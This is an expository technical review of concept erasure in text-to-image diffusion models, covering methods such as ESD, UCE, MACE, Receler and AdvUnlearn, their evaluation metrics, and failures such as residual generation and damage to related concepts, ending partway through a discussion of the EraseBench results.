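# Failure modes after machine unlearning in generative models, and why a systematic analysis of them is missing

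## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content. The content to remove, such as nudity, a living painter's style or an actor's face, is called the target concept. Anything else the generator could produce is a retained concept, and should look the same after the change as before. Concept erasure is the usual form of machine unlearning in image generators. Machine unlearning originally aimed only to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. But as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), there is no known list of training examples for a concept like nudity. The model may have learned it from a large and unknown share of its data, so most erasure methods start from the concept's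 name.

Models often fail in some way after a concept is erased. The erased concept can reappear, images of related subjects can get worse, and a prompt that mentions several things can produce an image that omits some of them. These failures depend largely on which part of the generator a method changes.

### From noise to picture

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model from 2022. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing erasure methods, still uses it as the base model for eleven of its twelve techniques.

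Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One part, the autoencoder, compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. During training, the developers add random noise to the latents of real images, and a second network, the U-Net, learns to predict that noise. The training loss is

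$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the U-Net with weights $\theta$.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, in the order *A-STAR* (2023) describes. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. The program draws a latent of pure noise, the U-Net removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, and the autoencoder turns the final latent into a picture. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so researchers can run the same prompt and seed before and after an erasure and compare the two pictures.

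The text encoder, usually a network such as CLIP or T5, gives each word or word fragment a vector, its embedding. The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each location in the half-finished image yields a query $Q$; each word yields a key $K$ and a value $V$, which come from multiplying its embedding by two weight matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. The layer then computes

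$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $d$ the length of the vectors. Roughly, the match between query and key determines where in the picture a word has influence, and the value determines what it contributes there.

Left to itself the U-Net follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to draw images of a given class, both with the class label and, at random moments, without it, so that it could make a conditional and an unconditional prediction for the same noisy input. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the place of the label. In the notation of the erasure papers, generation then uses

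$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the model makes its plain conditional prediction. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that when $\alpha$ is above 1, the image also moves away from what the model would draw without a prompt. A typical value is 7.5. Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

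### Why developers erase concepts instead of retraining

Explicit content is the most common reason to erase a concept. Gandikota and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, which are user prompts that tend to produce such content. A nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 of the images. Artists object that a prompt with a painter's name can produce passable imitations of the painter's work, and several of them sued the makers of Stable Diffusion in 2023. Celebrities' likenesses raise concerns about portrait rights and deepfakes, and copyright is also a reason to erase protected characters from films and comics.

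A filter on the finished images takes little compute, but anyone who holds the code and weights of an open model can switch it off. Retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors, according to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and filtering the data may not remove the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, still produced 417 flagged images on the I2P prompts, a little over half as many as an earlier version, and users complained of poorer pictures in general. Mansi and colleagues attribute the remaining flagged images to compositionality, a model's ability to combine parts of its training images into something that was in none of them. Retraining does provide the formal standard for unlearning, the retrained reference. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video,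 and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) builds on this standard but also describes retraining as often impractical.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training against the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, turns guidance around. The new model should produce an image $x$ less often the more readily the original model would associate it with the target $c$:

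$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then turns the fraction into a difference between a conditional and an unconditional term. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, an estimate of just such a gradient, so the aim becomes a target for the noise prediction:

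$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$. Guidance pushes the image toward the prompt, so with the sign reversed, ESD trains the model to push the image away from it whenever the prompt is the target.

Each training step begins with the new model partly denoising a latent under the prompt $c$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with $c$ and once without, and the formula combines the two predictions. Training adjusts the new model until its own prediction for $c$ matches the combination. A thousand such steps, each on a single latent, are enough, and the procedure needs only the concept's name, with no outside images. If the unconditional prediction doesn't change, ordinary guidance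 at generation time multiplies the push away from the target by $\alpha$, so the effect in finished images is stronger than $\eta$ alone would produce.

The effect of ESD also depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it works only when the target is named in the prompt. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and works even when the target isn't named in the prompt. This makes it suitable for erasing nudity but not artistic styles, because erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in the manner of other artists. Neither variant's loss includes a term for retained concepts, so any protection for them comes from the choice of weights, the small number of training steps and a low $\eta$.

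### Unified Concept Editing: solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that requires no training. UCE calculates new values for $W_k$ and $W_v$ and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged.

The user supplies two sets of text embeddings. The edited set $E$ holds the targets, and each target $c_i$ comes with an anchor concept $c_i^*$ to which the edit redirects it. For the artist Kelly McKernan the anchor might be "art"; for nudity it is the empty prompt. The preserved set $P$ holds concepts that should stay put, such as other artists, and so does the work of a retain set, the name for prompts or images that hold chosen concepts in place during erasure. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

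$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The first sum makes the target's embedding produce the anchor's output, and the second holds the outputs for $P$ where they were. Since the expression is quadratic in $W$, setting its derivative to zero gives an exact answer. Write $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$ for the anchor's output and $M = \sum_{c \in E \cup P} c\,c^T$ for a matrix built from all the embeddings in both sets. The answer is then the old matrix plus a correction:

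$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \left[\sum_{c_i \in E}\left(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i\right) c_i^T\right] M^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. It requires the inverse of $M$, which exists only if the embeddings span the entire embedding space. A short list of names does not span it, so the supplement to *Unified Concept Editing* (2024) adds preservation terms along every axis of that space. According to *Empty SPACE* (2026), these terms also help keep other concepts unchanged.

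The solution also makes it possible to see where side effects come from. Multiplying both sides by any embedding $x$ gives the change that the edit makes to the output for $x$:

$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,x = \sum_{c_i \in E}\left(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i\right)\left(c_i^T M^{-1} x\right)$$

The first factor is the redirection intended for the target. The second is a number that measures how much $x$ overlaps with the target, after accounting for everything in $P$. A concept whose embedding overlaps with the target's therefore receives part of the same redirection, even when this is unwanted. Adding that concept to $P$ reduces its share. A phrase that refers to the target but has little overlap with it may still produce the target. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased.

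### MACE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and inference-time methods

A word's meaning spreads to neighbouring words in a prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. Their method, MACE, first uses a closed-form edit similar to UCE's to remove the target's meaning from the surrounding words. It then trains a LoRA module, a small addition to the weights, for each target to suppress attention to it in the part of the image where it would appear. A further closed-form step merges the modules, for up to 100 targets at once.

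Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after each cross-attention layer and trains them to match ESD's target. Together, the erasers are 0.37% of the size of the U-Net. A mask confines their effect to the region of the image that the erased concept would occupy. Training alternates with a search for adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to bring the concept back, so that the erasers also learn to block them.

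In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present AdvUnlearn, which uses the same alternation. They found that adding adversarial training to plain ESD noticeably harmed image quality, so they added a retain set of ordinary prompts on which the new model must match the old one. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which users can then plug into other diffusion models.

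*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time intervention. Inference-time methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE and TraSCE change the guidance or internal signals during generation but leave the weights unchanged, so they are easy to add, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove them. Some erasure methods do not work on newer kinds of generator. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, while MACE depends on diffusion schedules and so cannot be used on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.

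### What the usual measures detect

Several common measures use CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. The CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its prompt, and papers usually report its average over thousands of captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. A lower average means that images generally match their prompts less well, but damage to a few concepts can leave the average almost unchanged, especially if COCO captions seldom mention them.

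CLIP classification instead takes a list of labels and picks the one closest to the image. *EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check separately for the target, its synonyms and its neighbours. It can detect when a request for a tiger no longer yields one. But it may still label a misshapen tiger as a tiger, and the result depends on which other labels are on the list.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of images. An image-recognition network extracts features from each image, and FID is the distance between the statistical distributions of those features in the two collections, so a lower value is better. It is sensitive to blur, artefacts and loss of variety. The calculation does not use the prompts, so a model that drew good dogs when prompted for cats, and vice versa, could keep its score.

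The ESD paper shows that these averages can fail to reflect damage to ordinary concepts. After erasure of nudity with $\eta = 1$, FID on COCO improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score barely moved, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. But a separate classifier's accuracy on images of ten ordinary kinds of object fell by 7%. With $\eta = 3$, the drop was 14% and FID rose to 17.27, but the CLIP score was still 0.1586.

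LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, is more sensitive than FID because researchers can use it to compare images generated from the same prompt and seed before and after erasure. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE, LPIPS reached 0.30, while FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. But a high LPIPS only means that the image has changed, and the new image may be just as good.

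A detector decides whether a particular concept appears in an image. Huang and colleagues use GroundingDINO for everyday objects, NudeNet for nudity, and Q16 for inappropriate content more broadly. Detectors can find a target in the corner of a crowded scene that a single label for the whole image would miss, but they give no information about the rest of the image. They also make mistakes; for example, the ESD team found that NudeNet raised too many false alarms for one body part and had to check those images by hand.

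Erasure of an artistic style is even harder to judge, so the ESD team asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21 before erasure and 1.12 after ESD-x. The artists' own work averaged only 3.85, so even human judges had considerable doubt about what belongs to an artist's style.

Question-answering scores such as TIFA break a prompt into questions (Is there a sofa? Is it red?) and have a vision-language model answer them from the image. The score is the share of answers that agree with the prompt. This is the most direct check of whether the image still shows each part of the prompt. It misses flaws that no question covers, such as a sofa with melted legs, and the vision-language model's mistakes can make the score wrong.

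### Three kinds of failure

Erasure may fail on the target concept itself. In residual generation, the target still appears in outputs after erasure, as when a model generates jeeps after "car" has been removed. In resurgence, the target returns after later training that was not meant to restore it. Detectors and classifiers can identify both failures if someone tries the right prompts and carries out the later training.

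Erasing a concept may also change retained concepts, which is called interference. After "cat" is removed, a prompt for a tiger may produce one with smeared stripes, or no tiger at all. A classifier will usually detect the total loss, called over-erasure, but is more likely to miss the smeared stripes.

Finally, the image may stop following the rest of the prompt. Suppose "cat" has been erased and a user asks for a cat asleep on a red sofa beside a lamp. A precise erasure would remove only the cat, but the altered model may also lose the lamp or turn the sofa grey. The standard criteria do little to rule this out. Lu and colleagues ask that an erasure block the target's name (efficacy), block its synonyms (generality) and leave unrelated prompts unaffected (specificity). A prompt that names the cat falls under efficacy, which requires a natural-looking image with little semantic alignment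 with the prompt, so a plain picture of the sky, with no sofa or lamp, would qualify.

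## Why failures after erasure were studied so little

The developers of the first erasure methods looked for side effects, but they used few prompts and mostly tested subjects that had little to do with the target. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares the tests in six method papers. All six used the I2P prompts for explicit content. For other concepts, ESD and UCE were tested with one prompt per concept, MACE with five, and Concept Ablation (which trains the model to draw a more general concept in place of the target) with ten. The number was 50 each for Receler and Selective Amnesia, which is based on continual learning.

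A typical prompt was "a photo of" followed by the concept's name. Real users add detail and may describe a subject without using its usual name, so a model can pass this test and still fail in use. According to Moon and colleagues, only one of the six papers, MACE, had measured damage to concepts closely related to the target.

### What the ESD and UCE papers measured

The original papers tested somewhat more than this comparison suggests. For ESD, the count of one prompt is right only for the object experiment. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one per model, and generated 500 images of each class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]". For each of five artists, they wrote 40 prompts and ran every prompt with four seeds, though many of the 40 were rewordings of "art by [artist]".

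The ESD paper also measured damage to retained concepts, which it called interference. Erasing one class lowered a classifier's accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2% on average. Erasing "French horn" did the most harm, lowering accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%. Those classes include a fish, a church and a golf ball, so the damage spread well beyond musical instruments. The paper still describes accuracy on the other classes as remaining high, with "some interference".

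In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues compared pictures in the styles of artists they had neither erased nor listed for preservation. They also repeated the object experiment without listing any concepts for preservation, and accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%.

Both teams tested retained concepts, but the object experiments included no close relatives of the target. Their ten classes come from Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection chosen because its classes are easy to tell apart. A UCE edit spills over to concepts whose embeddings overlap with the target's, so erasing "golf ball" would probably affect related concepts such as "tennis ball" or "golf club". Good accuracy on churches and chainsaws is weak evidence that the model can still generate those related objects.

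### How an average hides local damage

Suppose that a generator can draw 1,000 concepts and that a classifier recognises each of them in 85% of images. An erasure then lowers ten neighbours of the target to 65% and leaves the other 990 alone. The new average is

$$\frac{990 \times 85 + 10 \times 65}{1000} = 84.8$$

Suppose erasing a concept lowers accuracy by 20 points on ten neighbouring concepts out of 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average then falls by 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error. With one image per concept, the standard error of the average is about 1.1 points. With 30,000 images, the size of the usual COCO test, it is still about 0.2 points, as large as the loss. If the tester instead generates 100 images of each of the ten neighbours, accuracy on those 1,000 images drops by 20 points, with a standard error of about 1.5.

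COCO averages can also be slow to reflect changes in a model. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase growing numbers of artists, the CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.32 for the original model to 31.22 after 50 erasures and 30.08 after 100. At 500 it was 21.06, and FID had jumped to 72.40. LPIPS, which compares images one by one, had been rising since the first few erasures, from 0.05 for one artist to 0.13 for ten and 0.22 for 50. So the edits were changing unrelated images, though not necessarily for the worse, long before the averages changed much.

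### UnlearnCanvas, the early exception

In 2024, Zhang, Fan and colleagues published UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that scores retained concepts separately. According to *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026), it covers 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, every image combines one style with one object, and a classifier identifies either the style or the object.

There are three main scores. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images for the target's prompts that the classifier no longer recognises as the target. In-domain retain accuracy measures how often the classifier recognises other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles after one style is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy measures how often it recognises concepts of the other kind, in this case objects. Before erasure the classifier is nearly always right, so the erasure very likely caused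 any later drop in its accuracy.

UnlearnCanvas's in-domain score improved on a COCO average. A method that removed Van Gogh by damaging every painter's style would score poorly, whatever it did to unrelated images such as photographs of kitchens. But UnlearnCanvas left out celebrities, copyrighted characters and explicit content, which are the main reasons for erasure. According to Moon and colleagues, it also used one prompt per concept and did not test whether an image still shows the rest of a prompt when that prompt names the erased target.

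When one style has been erased, the in-domain score is an average over the other 59. If three close relatives of the target each lost 40 points, the score would fall by only about two. That may be why Moon and colleagues did not credit UnlearnCanvas with testing close relatives. The benchmark's heatmap shows accuracies pair by pair, so it is more useful for finding such losses.

### Two years of claims that nobody had looked

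In HUB, which appeared in October 2024, Moon and colleagues wrote that earlier evaluations had neglected the broader effects of erasure, including unintended side effects. They knew of UnlearnCanvas and of MACE's test on related concepts, and made the moderate claim that no earlier work had covered as many aspects as theirs.

EraseBench followed in January. Its paper, *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), reported a "critical gap" in the evaluation of altered models and credited only a few earlier works with a critical look at the limits of erasure. One of these showed that special prompts can recover erased concepts. Another, probably UnlearnCanvas, covered a wide range of objects and styles, and Amara and colleagues describe it as a check that no trace of the erased concept remains. If it was UnlearnCanvas, that description omits its two retention scores,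 the part closest to their own subject.

In June 2025, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues presented a paper on fine-grained erasure at a computer vision conference. Benitez Pereira and colleagues call it pioneering but object that its evaluation of interference used at most four target classes, chosen on the assumption that only similar concepts interfere with each other.

In September 2026, Benitez Pereira and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, interference had "never been systematically investigated". They called their three test sets the first benchmarks for analysing it. Their bibliography lists UnlearnCanvas, HUB and the paper by Thakral and colleagues, but omits the ESD paper and EraseBench, which had been public for 20 months and had tested five erasure methods on more than 100 concepts. They cite a 2026 paper on forgetting in language models for earlier use of the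 word "interference", although the ESD team had used it for the same problem in image generators in 2023.

Earlier papers had tested for failures after erasure, so the claim that they were neglected is not literally true. The ESD paper erased ten concepts one at a time and tested the other nine each time, and UnlearnCanvas did something similar on a larger scale.

A narrower version of the claim holds up better. The earlier studies measured how much erasure damaged retained concepts, either on average or for related concepts that the researchers had picked in advance. They did not produce definitions that other teams adopted, or a tested way to predict which concepts an erasure will damage. I-CARE has not solved the prediction problem either, since none of its similarity measures did this well enough to be useful on a new set of concepts.

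### Causes on record and causes inferred

Researchers lack a shared vocabulary for these failures. The ESD and UCE papers use "interference". Moon and colleagues write of an "over-erasing effect" and call their score pinpoint-ness. Amara and colleagues use "concept entanglement", "spillover degradation" and "ripple effects", and call their score sensitivity, although a high value means that related concepts have survived. Thakral and colleagues use "concept adjacency" and "collateral forgetting". Neighbouring fields already had names for similar problems, such as catastrophic forgetting, when a network loses an old task while learning a new one, and negative transfer, when knowledge from one domain harms performance in another.

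Researchers also have no agreed definition of a concept, as Moon and colleagues point out, so it is unclear what counts as a concept's neighbour. For Mickey Mouse, it could be Minnie Mouse, Donald Duck or an ordinary mouse. The vocabulary may have kept researchers from finding one another's work. This is an inference, but it would explain why I-CARE does not cite EraseBench.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing. A team that erases each of 100 concepts separately and tests all 100 each time needs 100 altered models and 10,000 pairs of erased and tested concepts. At ten images per pair, that is 100,000 images for a single method. In the I-CARE study, each erased concept took about three hours of computing. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports using mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4, by then four years old, to save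 computation. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites limited time and computing as the reason for not comparing its method with every existing one.

But limited compute can't be the whole explanation. The ESD object experiment required 55,000 images, 500 for each of ten classes from each of eleven models (the original and ten altered ones). The 30,000 images of a standard COCO test would be enough for 100 images each of 300 concepts close to the target. And with a fast method such as UCE, the erasures take almost no compute. Researchers were able to run large tests, but they used most of them on subjects far from the target.

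Unreliable detectors make local damage harder to measure. Moon and colleagues tried two vision-language models as detectors. InternVL2.5 was right on 83.2% of images of Disney characters and 82.5% of images in various artistic styles, and Qwen2.5-VL was right on 85.1% and 76.1%. If a detector is wrong 17% of the time, whether or not the character is present, it will understate the damage. For example, when a retained character goes from appearing in every image to appearing in 80%, the detection rate falls from 83% to about 70%, so a loss of 20 points is measured as about 13.

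Detectors also influence which concepts researchers test. Sun and colleagues built their celebrity test from 200 people whose generated portraits a face detector recognises reliably, so the results apply to faces that the model draws well. Testing concepts that a detector rarely recognises is also a problem. In the ESD experiment, the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so accuracy had little room to fall. The error rates are documented, but the claim that they discouraged work on side effects is an inference that none of these papers makes.

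Differences between set-ups made it hard to build on earlier results. The CLIP score of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions is 0.1592 in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper, even though the two papers share three authors. The ESD team quoted a FID of 16.90 for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion from the paper that introduced it, but got 18.71 when they ran it themselves. For the strongest setting, the quoted FID was 18.76 and their own was 25.29.

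Results for erasure itself vary as much. In the UCE paper, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images, while in tests by Sun and colleagues the average for UCE was about 13.5%. The two experiments used different objects and different classifiers, and the results don't show which difference explains the gap.

Much of the field's attention went to attacks instead. Moon and colleagues cite seven papers on finding prompts that bring unwanted concepts back, and Chatthee and colleagues describe a growing focus on resistance to such prompts. Their measurements suggest that a method can resist attacks well but change retained concepts more. They erased nudity with several methods and then tried to recover it, which worked 4% of the time against STEREO, a method designed to resist attacks, and 69% of the time against ESD. They also compared images of retained concepts with the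 original model's using CMMD, which, like FID, measures the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 139.47 for STEREO and 13.94 for ESD. The interest in attacks is documented, but the idea that it drew effort away from retained concepts is a plausible guess.

The last cause, that researchers are rewarded more for new methods than for tests, is entirely inferred. Most of the tests described here come from papers that propose a method, so the people who developed the method also chose which concepts to test and which averages to report. A new method with better scores is an obvious paper to write, while a careful study of the damage done by existing methods takes longer and doesn't give researchers a method of their own. These incentives needn't lead to concealment, since the ESD team published its worst results in full, but they would explain why so many papers measured side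 effects only briefly.

### Method papers in 2026

The two method papers from 2026 give some indication of how far habits have changed, though they can't represent the whole field. Both use Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their main experiments and FLUX, a newer generator, for smaller ones. Neither paper cites UnlearnCanvas, HUB or EraseBench.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure, which Sun and colleagues published in May, rotates the weights of a cross-attention layer instead of adding a correction to them. To test the method on objects, they erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and generated 200 images per class with a single prompt, "a photo of the" followed by the class name. The classes include close pairs, such as cat and dog or deer and horse, but the paper reports one average for the nine retained classes. Nine of the ten anchor concepts, to which the method redirects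 the erased classes, also come from CIFAR-10. When "cat" is erased, for example, the method redirects it to "dog", which is also its closest relative in the test.

For artistic styles, Sun and colleagues checked retention only with FID and CLIP scores on 10,000 COCO captions. After erasing Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they gave no score for any other painter's style. Their test covers less on this point than the UCE paper's did in 2023.

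Their celebrity test does include related concepts. They erased up to 100 people and measured recognition of 100 others, which was 94.42% after the largest erasure, compared with 97.51% in the original model. However, those 100 others were also the retain set, so the method was tested on the same people it had been explicitly set to protect. The result shows that the protection works for names on the list, but someone who erases an actor from a public model can't list everyone users might ask for.

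Chatthee and colleagues addressed this problem directly in October. They argue that existing methods can preserve general subjects, such as those in COCO, but that preserving close peers, such as Will Smith after Barack Obama is erased, remains unsolved. They therefore kept the test peers out of the erasure procedure for both their own method and those they compared it with. For each target, they generated 100 images to check the erasure. To check retention, they generated 25 images of each of 50 other celebrities or 50 other artistic styles, depending on the target, and one image for each of 5,000 COCO captions.

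This is a much better test than one prompt and a COCO average, but it has gaps. Chatthee and colleagues report CMMD averaged over the erased concepts, so a reader can't see which peers got worse. They also drew the peers at random instead of choosing those most similar to the target. The 50 artists all have names that begin with A, from Aaron Douglas to Alex Colville, and several are photographers. The erased artists were Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Jackson Pollock. Neither Renoir nor Pissarro is on the list, though damage from erasing Monet would be most likely to show in painters like them.

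Chatthee and colleagues measured retention for copyrighted characters and nudity only on COCO captions, because they knew of no standard set of comparable concepts. Two years earlier, Moon and colleagues had published a procedure that finds related concepts by taking the 100 dictionary words that CLIP scores as closest to the target. They had applied it to ten pieces of intellectual property, including Mickey Mouse, one of the characters that Chatthee and colleagues erased.

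## Damage to related concepts: the EraseBench experiments

EraseBench tests how erasing a concept affects closely related ones, which most earlier experiments had left out. Amara and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025. They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of five methods (ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn), then prompted each altered model for related concepts.

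The EraseBench team expected damage wherever two concepts are entangled, meaning that they share features because they look alike, have related meanings or often occur together. To illustrate this, the team used heatmaps of which parts of an image each word in the prompt influenced. The heatmaps for "snake" and "turtle" overlap, while those for "cat" and "elephant" are separate. The team did not measure this overlap for every pair in the benchmark, so the experiments can show that related concepts are damaged but not that entanglement is the cause.

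### How the team chose the relatives

EraseBench covers over 100 concepts and four kinds of relation between them. Among the concepts to be erased, ten are objects with visual lookalikes, such as a cat, which is grouped with the tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther. Fifteen are artists, each grouped with two others who worked in a similar style, as Monet is with Pissarro and Sisley. Ten come from familiar word pairs, such as sun and moon or lock and key.

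The remaining eight targets are meant to test subsets and supersets. Ideally, a developer could erase black cats and keep cats in general. However, most of the pairs in this group are siblings, such as goldfish and guppy, latte and espresso, or lemon and lime. The results are a useful further test of close relatives, but they provide little evidence on whether a method can erase part of a category.

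Amara and colleagues found many of the relatives by asking a language model for concepts similar to each target. They also used the ImageNet hierarchy and, for artists, the WikiArt collection. People then checked the lists and removed concepts that image generators drew badly, which made later losses easier to detect. However, the benchmark covers only relatives that a language model or a researcher thought of. The published lists also contain some errors. A violin is listed as a relative of the emerald, and the koala has the same four relatives as the spider, including the centipede and the pill bug. The koala's entry is probably a copying error, because an example image in the paper pairs the koala with a tree kangaroo.

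A language model also wrote the prompts, more than ten per concept. They range from "A tiger." to a full scene with rocks, mountains and a blue sky, and this variety is much closer to ordinary use than a single "photo of" prompt. The team generated ten images per prompt with different seeds, so each concept had at least 100 images.

### Which concepts CLIP still recognised

The main scores use CLIP to classify the generated images. Efficacy is the share of images generated from the target concept's own prompts that CLIP still labels as the target. Generality is the same share for paraphrases, such as "kitten" and "tabby" after "cat" has been erased. Lower values are better for both, despite their names. Sensitivity is the share of images generated for related concepts that should be retained that CLIP labels correctly, so higher is better.

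The table gives the average scores, in per cent, that Amara and colleagues report. The efficacy and generality columns come from the test on similar objects, and the other four each give sensitivity for one kind of relation.

| Model | Efficacy | Generality | Similar objects | Similar artists | Subset and superset | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
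| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |

On similar objects, the four methods other than UCE each lost about 20 points. The differences between them are smaller than their standard errors, so this measure gives no reason to prefer one over another. UCE lost only 2.3 points, but it erased the target weakly. CLIP still detected the target in 41.8% of images, and paraphrases brought it back about two-thirds of the time. Chatthee and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2026. In their examples, ESD noticeably changed concepts it should have kept, while UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse.

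Damage was greater for artists than for objects. After Receler erased one painter, recognition of similar painters fell from 69.1% to 22.8%. Erasing one member of a word pair also damaged the other, even where the two things look quite different. Recognition of keys fell from 98% to 30% when Receler erased "lock", and to 50% when MACE did, which suggests that damage doesn't require visual resemblance. But the word pairs also include cat and dog, and pen and pencil, which do look alike, so their average can't separate the effect of association from that of appearance.

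The averages also hide large differences between individual concepts. When UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. Gandikota and colleagues could not have detected this in the UCE paper, because their object test included no concepts closely related to the target.

In another example, erasing "cat" with Receler reduced recognition of tigers from 100% to 27% and of lynxes from 94% to 12%. AdvUnlearn reduced cats to 19% and kept tigers at 99%, but it left kittens at 87%. Its high score on tigers is less impressive because it missed "kitten", an obvious paraphrase of the target.

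CLIP's labels are less reliable for some concepts than for others. It recognised only 53% of the original model's seals. After the team erased "seal", the figure rose to 68% with ESD, 74% with UCE and 67% with MACE. Erasure is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing seals. More likely, CLIP had been giving many of the original images a neighbouring label, such as "harbor seal", and the altered images happened to fit the plain label better. The averages are less affected by such labelling problems, but they still contain some of the error.

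Amara and colleagues also tested concepts unrelated to the target. After they erased "cat", "goat" or "seal", CLIP still recognised every hot air balloon and every house, whichever erasure method they used. They concluded that the methods do little or no harm to concepts that are not entangled with the target. EraseBench's evidence for this is much weaker than its good evidence of damage to related concepts, because it comes from only two subjects, both of which the model draws perfectly. In contrast, the ESD team had found large losses on unrelated classes when they erased "French horn".

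### A combined score that favours strong erasure

A harmonic mean can combine the three object scores into one number. It first turns efficacy and generality around, so that higher is always better. ESD left the target in 24.5% of images and its paraphrases in 50.5%, so it counts as successful in 75.5% and 49.5%. Its sensitivity stays at 65.9. The combined score is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{75.5}+\frac{1}{49.5}+\frac{1}{65.9}} = 61.7$$

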